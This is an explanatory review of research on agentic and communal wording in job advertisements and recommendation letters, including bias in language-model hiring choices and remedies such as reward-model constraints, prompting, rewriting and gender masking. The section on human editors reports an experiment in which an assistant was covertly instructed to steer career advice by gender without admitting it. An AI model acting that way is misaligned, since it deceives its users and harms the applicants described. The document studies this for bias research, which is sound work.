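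*Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) provides the word lists that several later studies use. The lists draw on earlier lists of agentic and communal words and of traits that people associate with men or women. The masculine words include *leader*, *competitive* and *dominant*, and the feminine words include *support*, *understand* and *interpersonal*. The lists do not match agency and communion exactly. For example, the paper gives "analyze markets" as masculine phrasing, although analysis is closer to competence than to ambition.

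They counted these words in 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites and in 3,640 advertisements for student placements at the University of Waterloo:

| Advertisements | Masculine words, male-dominated fields | Masculine words, female-dominated fields | Feminine words, male-dominated fields | Feminine words, female-dominated fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job sites | 0.97% | 0.70% | 0.57% | 0.67% |
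| Student placements | 1.12% | 0.91% | 0.67% | 0.65% |

Only the differences in masculine words are statistically significant, and they amount to about one word in a 400-word advertisement. Gaucher and colleagues see this asymmetry as evidence against social role theory, which predicts more feminine words in fields where more women work. They prefer social dominance theory, which holds that institutions work to keep lower-status groups out of positions held by higher-status groups.

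German advertisements show a more symmetrical pattern. Damelang, Rückel and Stops (2024), in *Gender Stereotyping in the Labor Market*, searched 952,151 advertisements from late 2019 for 88 agentic and 73 communal words. For each of 710 occupations, they determined which kind was more common:

| Occupations | Mostly communal | Mostly agentic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 33% |
| Health and social services | 91% | 8% |
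| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 42% | 53% |
| Leadership and supervision | 39% | 59% |
| No leadership or supervision | 66% | 30% |

This result fits social role theory at least as well as social dominance theory. It can't decide between the two, because a ratio does not show whether advertisements for nurses contain more communal words or just fewer agentic ones. Advertisements for leadership jobs do not always use agentic wording. In health and social services, six of the seven leadership occupations had mostly communal advertisements.

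The words were rare. The search found about 198,000 of them in the advertisements' job descriptions, so at least 79% of the descriptions contained none. A chatbot that put one agentic word in every job description would use such words more than ten times as often as German employers did.

Gendered wording in job advertisements may keep women out of a field or merely reflect who already works there, and counting words can't show which. *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender* tries to separate the two using 28.6 million British advertisements from 2018 to 2023. It reports that the wording and the gender makeup of the workforce influence each other.

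### Appeal and belonging

Gaucher and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by writing masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for six jobs, including engineer, nurse and real estate agent. The masculine advertisement for a nurse promised "superior medical treatment", and the feminine one promised care "sympathetic to the needs of our patients." In the first experiment, 43 students estimated that the share of women was about six percentage points lower in the jobs advertised with masculine wording.

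In the second, 63 women and 33 men rated how appealing each job was on a seven-point scale. Women gave jobs with masculine wording an average of 4.16 and jobs with feminine wording 4.50, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect did not differ significantly between types of job, such as nurse and engineer. Men gave jobs with masculine wording 4.61 and jobs with feminine wording 4.22. Gaucher and colleagues describe this preference as slight, but it was no smaller than women's preference for feminine wording. It was not statistically significant, though there were only half as many men. No effect was found among the 37 men in a later sample.

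In the third experiment, which explored the reason, 118 women each read one version of the real estate advertisement. Those who read the masculine version found the job less appealing (3.86 versus 4.34) and felt less sure that they would belong there (3.71 versus 4.09), but they were about equally confident that they could do the work. Statistically, belonging accounted for roughly 60% of the effect on appeal. However, the women rated appeal and belonging in the same sitting, and disliking a job may itself make someone feel that she would not fit in.

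These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary advertisements. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions, compared with about 1% of real advertisements. The two versions also differed somewhat in what they offered, such as sympathetic care in one and superior treatment in the other. The participants were psychology students who rated jobs without applying for any.

### Effects on real applications

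In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (2023), Emilio Castilla of MIT and Hye Jin Rho of Michigan State University scored almost 300,000 postings on a North American recruiting platform by how feminine or masculine the wording was, and studied how job seekers responded. People who viewed these postings sent recruiters more than 590,000 inquiries, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women* reports that when the wording was one standard deviation more feminine, the probability that a woman rather than a man inquired rose by only 0.3%.

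In an experiment, Castilla and Rho also randomly assigned a masculine, feminine or neutral job description to about 1,500 people who had clicked on a link to a part-time research job. The wording had no significant effect on whether women applied. If half of these people were women, about 250 women saw each version, which is too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The platform data are therefore stronger evidence that the effect is small.

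He and Kang (2025), in *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*, reach a more favorable conclusion about rewriting. They worked with a Canadian investment firm that reposted the same entry-level job about once a month. In January 2019, the firm replaced masculine phrases with neutral ones, which cut masculine words from 1.52% of the text to 0.6%. In *A fair hiring hack*, Kang and He report that women's share of applicants immediately rose by about 4% and stayed higher for ten months. They presumably mean percentage points, because a 4% relative increase would be less than one point and hard to detect among 3,503 applicants.

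This change was in real applications, but it was for one job at one firm, with no control group. Other changes in early 2019, at the firm or among its competitors, could have contributed. The two researchers also compared 576 advertisements at another large Canadian company. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* reports that women made up 41% of applicants for jobs with less masculine wording than average and 34% for those with more. The advertisements were for different jobs, so the wording may explain little of that gap.

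He and Kang's work also shows that comparing men with women can miss part of the effect. In a pilot survey, almost a third of the men reacted negatively to masculine wording. In a later experiment with 790 people, the neutral advertisement appealed more to men for whom being a man mattered less and to women for whom being a woman mattered more. A chatbot that favored agentic wording could therefore discourage some men as well, and the ratio of women to men would then change less than if it discouraged only women.

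Grammatical gender may matter more than agentic vocabulary. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomly assigned gender-neutral language to postings on a Spanish-language technology platform and found that it attracted more women. In a German field experiment, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle found that adding three characters to make a job title gender-fair can noticeably expand the pool of applicants. Both experiments tested grammatical forms that explicitly include or omit women, so they aren't evidence about words like "ambitious".

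The two sets of figures on vocabulary give a rough range for the possible effect of a reward model's preference. Training on a fourfold preference for agentic advertisements would raise their share from, say, 50% to 80%. If an agentic advertisement lowers women's share of applicants by 4 points, as the Canadian firm's experience suggests, women's average share would fall by 1.2 points. The recruiting platform's figures would imply a fall of less than 0.2 points, even if agentic and communal advertisements differed by two standard deviations.

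### Advertisements written by language models

There is very little research on gendered wording in job advertisements written by language models. An early study, *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022), used lists of gender-coded words to measure bias in advertisements by GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 is too old to be a good guide to the chatbots employers use now.

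No published study seems to have compared job advertisements written by model families with agentic and communal leanings, such as Llama and Gemma. Their different rankings of "freedom" and "love" are weak evidence that their advertisements would differ. An advertisement has to describe duties and requirements, so a model has less choice in writing one than in answering a question about the greatest thing ever.

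Prompts can change the wording of job advertisements that a language model drafts. For a job-matching experiment in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to draft 20 agentic and 20 communal advertisements, using words from the lists by Gaucher and colleagues. One agentic advertisement is for a regional director "bold enough to meet reckless deadlines", and one communal advertisement is for a team assistant who shows "small kind gestures." Kitahara edited the drafts, so they don't show exactly what the model wrote. They also don't show how the model words an advertisement when a user simply asks for one.

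A researcher could easily test ordinary requests by having several models write job advertisements for many occupations from the same duties and requirements, then comparing the results with employers' own advertisements for those jobs. If a model's advertisements for engineers and nurses differed more in agentic wording than the employers' did, the model would be exaggerating the stereotype. Running the test on the published versions of Tülu 3 from before and after preference training would show what that training contributes.

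### Choosing between Mr. X and Ms. X

Some employers and job boards also use language models to decide which people and jobs belong together. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six open models 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal. For each one, the model had to choose whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. The researchers then repeated the test with the two candidates in the opposite order:

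| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman, order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% |

Ministral's choices evidently depended on position in the prompt and hardly at all on gender. Model family is also a poor guide to how a model will answer, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same developer and size but gave very different answers.

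Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined the advertisements' wording only for Llama 3.1, whose choices were stable. The model was more likely to choose the woman when an advertisement mentioned empathy or motivating others, and the man when it mentioned aggression or supervision. More generally, words about communication and helping others were associated with choosing the woman, and words about money, power and technology with choosing the man. Individual words predicted almost half of the variation in the model's probability of choosing the woman.

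The apparent response to agentic and communal language may be a response to the job itself, because the analysis of words did not hold the occupation constant. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to write advertisements that describe the same job in different words.

### Forty advertisements and six small models

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on their 40 advertisements: Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, each model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The prompt described the candidate only by gender and as someone exploring new opportunities. In another, the model acted as a male or female job seeker and rated its own interest in the job.

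Each average in the table covers 120 ratings, from six models and 20 advertisements:

| Role of the model | Gender | Agentic ads | Communal ads | Change from agentic to communal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | +0.82 |
| Recruiter | Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | +0.26 |
| Job seeker | Woman | 8.35 | 8.47 | +0.12 |
| Job seeker | Man | 8.46 | 8.22 | −0.23 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalizes women in the recruiter's ratings. The change is highly significant for women but not for men. But women scored only 0.13 points lower than men for agentic advertisements, and 0.42 points higher for communal ones. About three quarters of the shift in the gender gap comes from women's higher scores when the wording is communal.

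The experiment had no neutral advertisements, so it can't show whether agentic wording lowers women's scores or communal wording raises them. It also had no candidates of unstated gender. A parallel experiment on racial bias included a version without a stated race as a baseline. A similar baseline for gender would show whether the models treat women or men differently from a candidate whose gender is unstated.

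"Bonus" may also be misleading, because the advertisements were for different jobs. The agentic ones were for a regional director, a corporate lawyer and a chief of staff, among others, while the communal ones were for a receptionist, a library assistant and a school aide. A job board that used these ratings might mainly steer women toward jobs that pay less.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi write that gender and wording interacted, but they report separate tests for women and men. A significant result for women and a nonsignificant one for men do not establish that the effects differ. A rough test of the difference, based on their effect sizes and treating all ratings as independent, gives a *p*-value of about 0.07, or about 0.006 after subtracting each model's average score. A real difference is likely, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the *p*-value of 0.00007 they report for women alone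 would suggest.

The ratings are not independent, because six models rated each advertisement for both a man and a woman. A better test would subtract the man's score from the woman's for each advertisement, average these differences over the models, and compare the 20 agentic advertisements with the 20 communal ones.

#### Titles, descriptions and the job seeker's role

The researchers also tested the models with only part of each advertisement. With the description alone, the change was significant for women (0.69 points) but not for men (0.28). With the job title alone, neither change was significant. Kitahara and Yamaguchi infer that the description's vocabulary causes the effect.

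That is plausible, because a title such as "Construction Project Manager" reveals the occupation but had no clear effect. The descriptions, however, reveal it in more detail, for example by mentioning young children or a plant floor. Testing pairs of advertisements for the same job, like the two versions that Gaucher and colleagues wrote for nurses, would separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of duties.

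The title result also shows a limit of measuring bias through embeddings, a popular method: an association in one model's embeddings may not affect another model's decisions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi used two other models to convert the texts into embeddings. The agentic titles were much closer to words such as "he" and "son" than the communal titles were, but titles alone did not significantly change the recruiter's ratings.

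When the models played job seekers, the effect on women disappeared, but the results suggest that stereotypes persisted, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that they largely disappear in this role. As women, the models rated communal advertisements 0.12 points higher than agentic ones, and as men, they rated them 0.23 points lower. This difference of 0.35 points compares with about 0.55 in the recruiter's role, and the same rough test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03.

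As recruiters, the models preferred communal advertisements by an average of 0.54 points, and more strongly for women. When the models acted as job seekers, the average preference almost disappeared, but much of the gender difference remained, with female and male personas leaning in stereotypical directions. Neither result predicts how real women and men would respond to the advertisements.

#### What the ratings could mean for job matching

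Taken individually, three of the six models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi 3) showed a significant change for women. With only 20 advertisements of each kind per model, the lack of a significant result for Llama 3.2 does not show that it differs from Gemma 3. Larger models may also behave differently, and a full résumé would give any model a better basis than gender for a recommendation.

If the averages held for a real job board, a writing assistant that consistently favored agentic language could affect women through the matching system. Raising the share of agentic advertisements from 50% to 80% would lower the average recommendation by about 0.25 points for women and 0.08 for men. No study has tested the combination of one model that writes the advertisement and another that selects who sees it.

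### The four-fifths rule and the EU AI Act

Kitahara and Yamaguchi relate their results to two sets of rules. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work, described how its "four-fifths rule" applies to software. If a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority group's, that counts as initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer has to show that the selection method is related to the job. For example, an employer that interviews 10% of male applicants should interview at least 8% of female applicants. The 7.7% estimated from the psychology department's letters would fall just short.

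A ratio of selection rates depends on the cut-off, which can't be determined from average ratings. Judging by the published effect sizes, the recruiter ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. Suppose that the ratings are normally distributed and that a job board sends each advertisement to the highest-scoring 10% of men and to all women who meet the same cut-off. About 8.5% of women would receive the agentic advertisements, which satisfies the rule. About 16% of women would receive the communal advertisements, so the men's rate would be only about 60% of the women's. Under these assumptions, the rule would flag the communal advertisements for disadvantaging men.

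The rule is also poorly suited to assessing the wording of advertisements, because it compares the people an employer selects with those who applied. The calculation leaves out women who did not apply because the wording discouraged them or because a job board never showed them the advertisement.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk and sets no numerical threshold. Providers must document how they manage risks and data, inform users and allow for human oversight. A system that ranks candidates clearly qualifies as high-risk, but the status of a chatbot that only drafts advertisements is less clear. Regulators can revise guidance and deadlines, so employers have to check which obligations currently apply.

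## Correcting the wording: prompts, rewriting, reward and human editors

An employer who wants to close an agency gap first has to decide what wording the letters should use. Advice differs on whether to use equal wording for equally qualified people, more agentic wording for everyone, or wording that follows the applicant's record and the requirements of the job. A remedy that meets one of these standards can fail another.

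### What counts as correct

Equal wording is the easiest standard to test. Education researchers Elby and Gupta (2015) write that if a woman and a man are equally friendly and equally brilliant, their letters should emphasize both qualities equally. A chatbot that meets this standard shows no agency gap between letters for candidates who differ only in gender. But the standard doesn't specify how much to emphasize each quality, so two letters pass if both praise only kindness or both praise only leadership.

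The case for more agentic wording starts with the claim that readers reward it. In a 2015 editorial, Marcia McNutt, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, objected to words like "nice" and "kind" in recommendation letters for research grants. Motherboard reports that she had reviewed 60 proposals and that more than 10% of the applicants had a letter containing material she considered inappropriate. She saw such words only in letters about women.

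Universities have turned this view into guidance for letter writers. *Avoiding Gender Bias in Reference Writing*, by the University of Arizona's Commission on the Status of Women, lists 11 "adjectives to avoid". Six are communal, such as "caring", "warm" and "helpful", and five describe effort or reliability, such as "diligent". Its 12 "adjectives to include" range from "ambitious" and "independent" to general praise such as "excellent". *Avoiding Bias in Letters of Recommendation*, a checklist from the University of California, San Francisco, recommends describing all students by their knowledge, skills and abilities.

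Research on readers supports part of this advice. Economists preferred letters that praised ability to letters that praised effort, and psychology professors gave lower ratings to more communal letters, though perhaps for other reasons. The lists go further than this evidence because they apply to every job, including those where warmth matters. Even their supporters disagree about whether to praise effort. McNutt counted "hard-working" among the useful descriptions, while the Arizona list includes it among the words to avoid. If every writer followed the list, readers would also learn less about any one applicant from the word "outstanding".

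Elby and Gupta object that such lists treat communal qualities as defects. They had recently praised a former student's humility and willingness to listen in a letter for an assistant professorship. They consider these qualities relevant because professors supervise students and run research groups. In their view, McNutt's advice would help a few more women advance but leave in place a "masculine" culture that drives women out of science. They accept that praising humility may hurt a candidate under current conditions, and have no firm solution. They suggest, among other things, that job descriptions ask for people who can create a supportive research group.

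McNutt argues from what selection committees value now, while Elby and Gupta argue about what committees should value. Someone writing one letter can hardly change the committee's values and has good reason to follow McNutt. But a chatbot's developer affects letters for many applicants. If the chatbot removed communal praise from all of them, committees that wanted to know who treats students well would have less information.

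Barker (2010), in *Avoiding Unintended Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation*, advises writers to compare each applicant with the requirements of the job. Before mentioning a stereotypically female trait, they should ask whether it is relevant and whether they have left out other strengths. By this standard, unequal letters can be correct. If Dr Reyes has trained six students and a colleague has trained none, her letter should contain more about teaching.

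This standard is the most sensible for real letters but the hardest to measure. A classifier can count agentic sentences, but the count doesn't show whether the applicant's file supports them. An auditor would need to list the facts about each applicant, judge which ones matter for the job, and check which of them the letter includes. Even that fails if the file is biased, for example if it consists of earlier reviews that overlooked a woman's achievements.

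### Changing the reward model

The reward model is the earliest point at which developers can intervene. They can choose a different base model, which Christian and colleagues found shifts the preference for agentic or communal words. They can also add preference data, which reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma but not between Llama and Qwen. Neither step targets a preference that depends on gender. If the annotators share a stereotype, adding more of their choices may teach it to the reward model more accurately.

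A developer can also add comparisons that target one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes this method for flaws such as jargon and vagueness. The researchers added the flaw to answers that people had rejected, paired each with the answer people had preferred, and trained the reward model further on these pairs and some ordinary ones. This reduced its excessive preference for all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness.

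If a developer treated communal wording as the flaw, this method would make the list of adjectives to avoid part of the reward model. To get equal wording for men and women, the developer would copy every comparison, swap the gender of the person described in the copy and keep the same winner. Suppose annotators chose the agentic sentence 80% of the time for men and 60% of the time for women. With equal numbers of comparisons, the combined data would show 70% for both. The gender-dependent preference *v* would fall from 0.98 to zero, but a uniform preference for agentic wording would remain.

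#### Fairness constraints

Choi and colleagues change the training objective instead of the data. Their method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss when the reward model treats groups differently. In its simplest form, it calculates the average probability that the reward model gives to people's actual choices in each group *i*:

$$q_i = E\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \mid \text{group } i\big]$$

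Training then keeps the difference between any two groups' averages below a chosen limit. If the difference exceeds the limit, the weight of the penalty rises until the reward model complies. Choi and colleagues test three constraints:

- Demographic parity compares the averages directly.
- Equalized odds compares them separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly.
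- Counterfactual fairness compares them among people who are alike in an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. Despite its name, it does not swap anyone's gender.

These constraints would not necessarily stop a reward model from learning a stereotype. Suppose annotators choose the agentic sentence 80% of the time for men and the communal sentence 80% of the time for women. A reward model that learns these rates exactly gives the annotators' choices an average probability of 0.68 in both groups and satisfies all three constraints. But *v* is 2.77, and with β at 1 that would multiply the men-to-women odds ratio by 16. FARO can correct a different problem, in which a reward model predicts one group's choices better than another's.

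The proof by Choi and colleagues that fairness carries over to the policy uses these same measures, so it offers no protection against a stereotype that the measures miss. The researchers also prove a limit on how much any reward can worsen unfairness:

$$\Delta(\pi) \le \Delta(\pi_0) + \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here Δ is the unfairness of the policy, and KL is its divergence from the starting point. The limit is too loose to help much with letters. In the earlier example of a fourfold communal preference, it would allow the agency gap to grow by about 60 percentage points, while the actual increase was 5.6 points.

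The experiments used three small models and BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The table gives bias scores for questions that don't contain enough information to answer, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
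| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, by 5% to 54%, and accuracy on these questions never dropped by more than 1.3 points. But the baseline was the original language model, not an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the data. Equalized odds helped much less than the other two constraints with the same data, which suggests that those two contributed to the improvement.

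The reward model scored the multiple-choice answers directly, so these results do not show what a chatbot trained with it would write. BBQ is also a poor guide to open-ended answers. Ordinary GRPO looked harmless on BBQ in experiments by Demir and colleagues. Their own remedy trains on paired prompts and directly compares the answers for a man and a woman. No one seems to have tested FARO on letters or on agentic wording.

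### Asking the chatbot to be fair

Most people who use a chatbot can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Wan and Chang tested whether this helps by adding a fairness instruction to 96 randomly chosen prompts for each kind of text in their benchmark. They compared the results with those of their own method, selective rewriting, in which their classifier finds the communal sentences in a finished text and the language model rewrites them to be more agentic.

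They report variances, from which one can calculate the approximate size of each agency gap but not its direction. The table shows these sizes in percentage points.

| Text | Model | No remedy | Fairness instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | ChatGPT | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| | Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Professor reviews | ChatGPT | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
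| | Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Reference letters | ChatGPT | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The instruction widened the gap in six of nine cases, and rewriting widened it in three. On Wan and Chang's overall measure, which also covers race and combinations of race and gender, rewriting had the lowest bias in five cases, the instruction in two, and the original text in two. For reference letters, rewriting had the lowest overall bias for all three models and reduced the average agency gap from 4.1 to 2.5 points.

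These differences are uncertain because the samples are small. Before Wan and Chang applied any remedy, Mistral's professor reviews had an agency gap of 4.1 points in the full benchmark but only 0.2 points in the sample, so a change of 2 or 3 points in one row of the table could easily be due to chance. The instruction's poor results across the table are better evidence than any single result.

Newer research is more favorable to prompts. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested three language models that recommend items to users, adding warnings against bias to the prompts. Telling a model to be fair improved fairness by 74% in the best case, and the recommendations stayed about as effective, but the model sometimes overpromoted particular groups. Recommending items is also a different task from describing a person.

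A more specific instruction may work better than a general request for fairness. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a larger and newer Llama model showed a gap of only 1.9 points when told to rely on the person's demonstrated experiences and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes. That instruction resembles Barker's advice to letter writers. But the researchers did not test the same model without it, so the small gap may be due more to the model or to the detailed biographies.

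A user who wants equal wording can also withhold the applicant's gender, for example by writing "the applicant" in the request and adding the name and pronouns afterwards. A preference that depends on gender then has little effect, unless other details in the file suggest the applicant's gender. The letter would still reflect any preference that applies to all applicants equally.

### Rewriting the draft

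Selective rewriting can narrow the agency gap without treating men and women differently. If it turns a fraction *q* of all communal sentences into agentic ones, an agentic share of *p* becomes

$$p' = p + q(1-p)$$

and the gap shrinks to $(1-q)$ times its original size. With *q* at 0.4, ChatGPT's letters in the full benchmark would go from 57.9% agentic for men and 53.3% for women to 74.7% and 72.0%. The gap would shrink from 4.7 to 2.8 points. Letters about women gain more because they contain more communal sentences to rewrite.

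This works only if rewriting succeeds equally often for everyone. Wan and Chang examined Mistral's professor reviews to find out why the method did badly on them. After rewriting, reviews of Black men were 68.7% agentic and reviews of Black women only 51.3%, the lowest share of any group. The published figures from before rewriting match the averages for the full benchmark, so they seem to come from it rather than from the 96 prompts. The table therefore can't show exactly how much each group gained. With only about a dozen prompts per group, the difference between Black men and Black women may also be partly due to chance.

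The same classifier selects sentences for rewriting and measures the result, so the method could appear to succeed by producing sentences that the classifier labels agentic even if readers wouldn't. Wan and Chang don't report whether human readers agree that the rewritten texts are less biased.

Accuracy is a more serious problem. In one of their examples, a review described a professor as approachable and always willing to help her students. The rewritten version credits her with "insightful feedback on assignments" that drives academic excellence, though the original contained nothing about her feedback. This does no harm in an invented review, but in a real reference letter the rewrite would add a made-up achievement and remove a true statement about the professor's kindness. The letter would follow the evidence less closely, even if the agency gap had closed.

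A safer rewriting tool would check the applicant's file for relevant achievements missing from the draft and add them. If it found none, it would leave the communal sentence unchanged. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) gives some reason to think that revision is a good stage to intervene. It adapts methods for reducing people's biases for use with language models, and reports that guided self-revision gave the most consistent improvements without reducing general reasoning ability. It did not test whether revised reference letters remain consistent with the applicant's file.

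### Masking gender in finished letters

An employer can't control how people write the letters it receives, but it can hide clues to gender before anyone reads them. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tested how well this works on 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology training program, 6,205 about men and 2,787 about women.

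The researchers replaced names with placeholders and changed every masculine word, such as "he" or "father", to its feminine counterpart. They then trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender from the remaining text. To find the words that revealed gender, they measured how much each word influenced the models' predictions and, separately, how distinctive it was of letters about one gender. They masked the ten most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and trained the models again.

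The table shows the average of two percentages, the share of women's letters and the share of men's letters that a model classified correctly. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Version of the letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only names removed | 99.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Gendered words also replaced | 57.3% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| Most influential words also masked | 56.0% | 57.0% | 50.0% |
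| Most distinctive words masked instead | 57.0% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

Replacing pronouns and other gendered words removed most of the information about gender. Masking more words made little difference for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. With about 900 letters in the test set, changes of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance, but DistilBERT's 57.3% is clearly above 50%.

Llama 2's result after masking is hard to interpret. Its overall accuracy rose to 69%, which is what a model gets by guessing "man" for every letter, and its other scores also fit that pattern. Either masking removed every clue the model could use, or its training failed. Alexander and colleagues describe DistilBERT's overall accuracy of 63% as well above chance, but always guessing "man" would have scored higher. The averages in the table are better evidence that some clues remain.

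The words that signaled gender only partly fit the stereotypes. "Delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" pointed to women, while "military" and "combat" pointed to men, but so did "humble" and "respectful". Masking "leadership" changed DistilBERT's guess from man to woman about nine times and from woman to man three times. Some of these words describe experience that matters to employers, so a program that deletes "military" and "combat" would remove relevant evidence about an applicant who served as a military doctor.

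Alexander and colleagues themselves object that masking hides applicants' good qualities and important experiences, and that it leaves gaps in sentences, which makes the letters better suited to software than to human readers. They suggest using such a tool to alert reviewers to gendered language instead. They had no data on which applicants the program accepted, so they could not test whether masking would change who gets in.

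### Whether a human editor catches the problem

Companies offering writing assistants can point out that a person reads each draft and remains responsible for it. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain and colleagues tested how much protection this human review gives. They asked 123 students at Brac University in Bangladesh to write career plans of at least 200 words for an imaginary graduate. Each student received one of four biographies, in either a male or a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

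The researchers randomly assigned about 40 students each to work without AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. The biased assistant's hidden instructions told it to steer men toward typically male occupations and women toward typically female ones without admitting it. Students had to send at least three requests to the assistant but wrote the final text themselves. The table shows the agentic share according to Wan and Chang's classifier, together with the results when the assistants wrote career plans on their own:

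| Writer | Plans for men | Plans for women | Agency gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 |
| Students with the biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 |
| Neutral assistant alone | 61.0% | 59.1% | 1.9 |
| Biased assistant alone | 63.1% | 28.8% | 34.3 |

The biased assistant widened the gap by making plans for women less agentic, while plans for men hardly changed. Students corrected some of the bias. Their plans for women were 48.1% agentic, a little more than halfway between the biased assistant's 28.8% and the 63.2% that students wrote unaided.

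The assistant's bias also affected which careers students recommended. With the biased assistant, 71% of students suggested an occupation that fit the gender stereotype, compared with 45% of those without AI and 39% of those with the neutral assistant.

The gap with the biased assistant was 21 points larger than with the neutral one, and a rough test based on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.001. The evidence is weaker for the comparison with no AI, where the difference was 12.5 points and the *p*-value is about 0.09. Hossain and colleagues did find a significant drop in agentic language about women in both comparisons.

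The neutral assistant may have reduced the students' own bias, but the difference from working without AI could be due to chance (*p* about 0.24). Most of the difference came from less agentic plans for men, which would be an improvement if the goal is equal wording, but not if the goal is more agentic wording for everyone.

None of the students who used an assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions. Those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their career recommendations slightly lower than those with the neutral one did. But each student saw only one biography, and a plan that emphasizes a woman's helpfulness looks biased only when compared with the plan for a man with the same record. People who check reference letters face the same difficulty, since they usually read one letter about one applicant.

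A prompt, not a reward model, produced the bias in this experiment. The biased assistant's gap of 34 points is at least six times as large as most gaps that audits have found in ordinary chatbots. If students passed on the same proportion of a 5-point gap, their own gap would grow by about 3 points, far too little for an experiment with 123 people to detect. The study shows that human authors can miss a strong bias, but it doesn't measure how much of a weaker bias they would remove.

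The students also didn't know that the study was about gender. An editor who is looking for gendered wording might do better, especially with a second version of the letter to compare. A writing tool could repeat the request with the applicant's gender changed and highlight the sentences that differ. The editor would then see that "persuaded two hospitals" appears in one version and "a joy to work with" in the other. Because chatbots' answers vary by chance, the tool should generate several letters for each gender and highlight only the differences that recur.

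### Reminding reviewers to cover both qualities

*Gender bias and performance feedback* (Burd, Bremner and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment that tested whether a reminder changes how people write. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral science to policy, worked with a large public sector employer in the UK on the trial, which covered 25,627 people who reviewed 4,328 senior managers in 2018 and 2019.

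Half the reviewers saw the usual form, which asked for a manager's main strengths and up to three examples. The other half saw a version that asked for examples of how the manager got along with others and led the team toward its goals. This wording doesn't mention gender, but it prompts reviewers to mention both communal and agentic qualities. The new form also asked for concrete suggestions on how the manager could improve.

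The new wording had no significant effect on the use of agentic or communal words for either men or women. It also did not make the manager's gender harder to guess from the text. Given one answer about a man's strengths and one about a woman's, a computer model correctly identified which was which about 60% of the time with either form. However, the share of reviewers who opened the form but wrote no comments rose from 15.4% to 19% with the new wording.

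One reason for the null result may be that the original form did not show the usual agency gap. Reviewers used more communal words about women's strengths than about men's, but also more agentic ones, probably because they wrote longer answers about women. The word lists, which Burd and colleagues took from research on job advertisements, may also miss much of what reviewers write about people.

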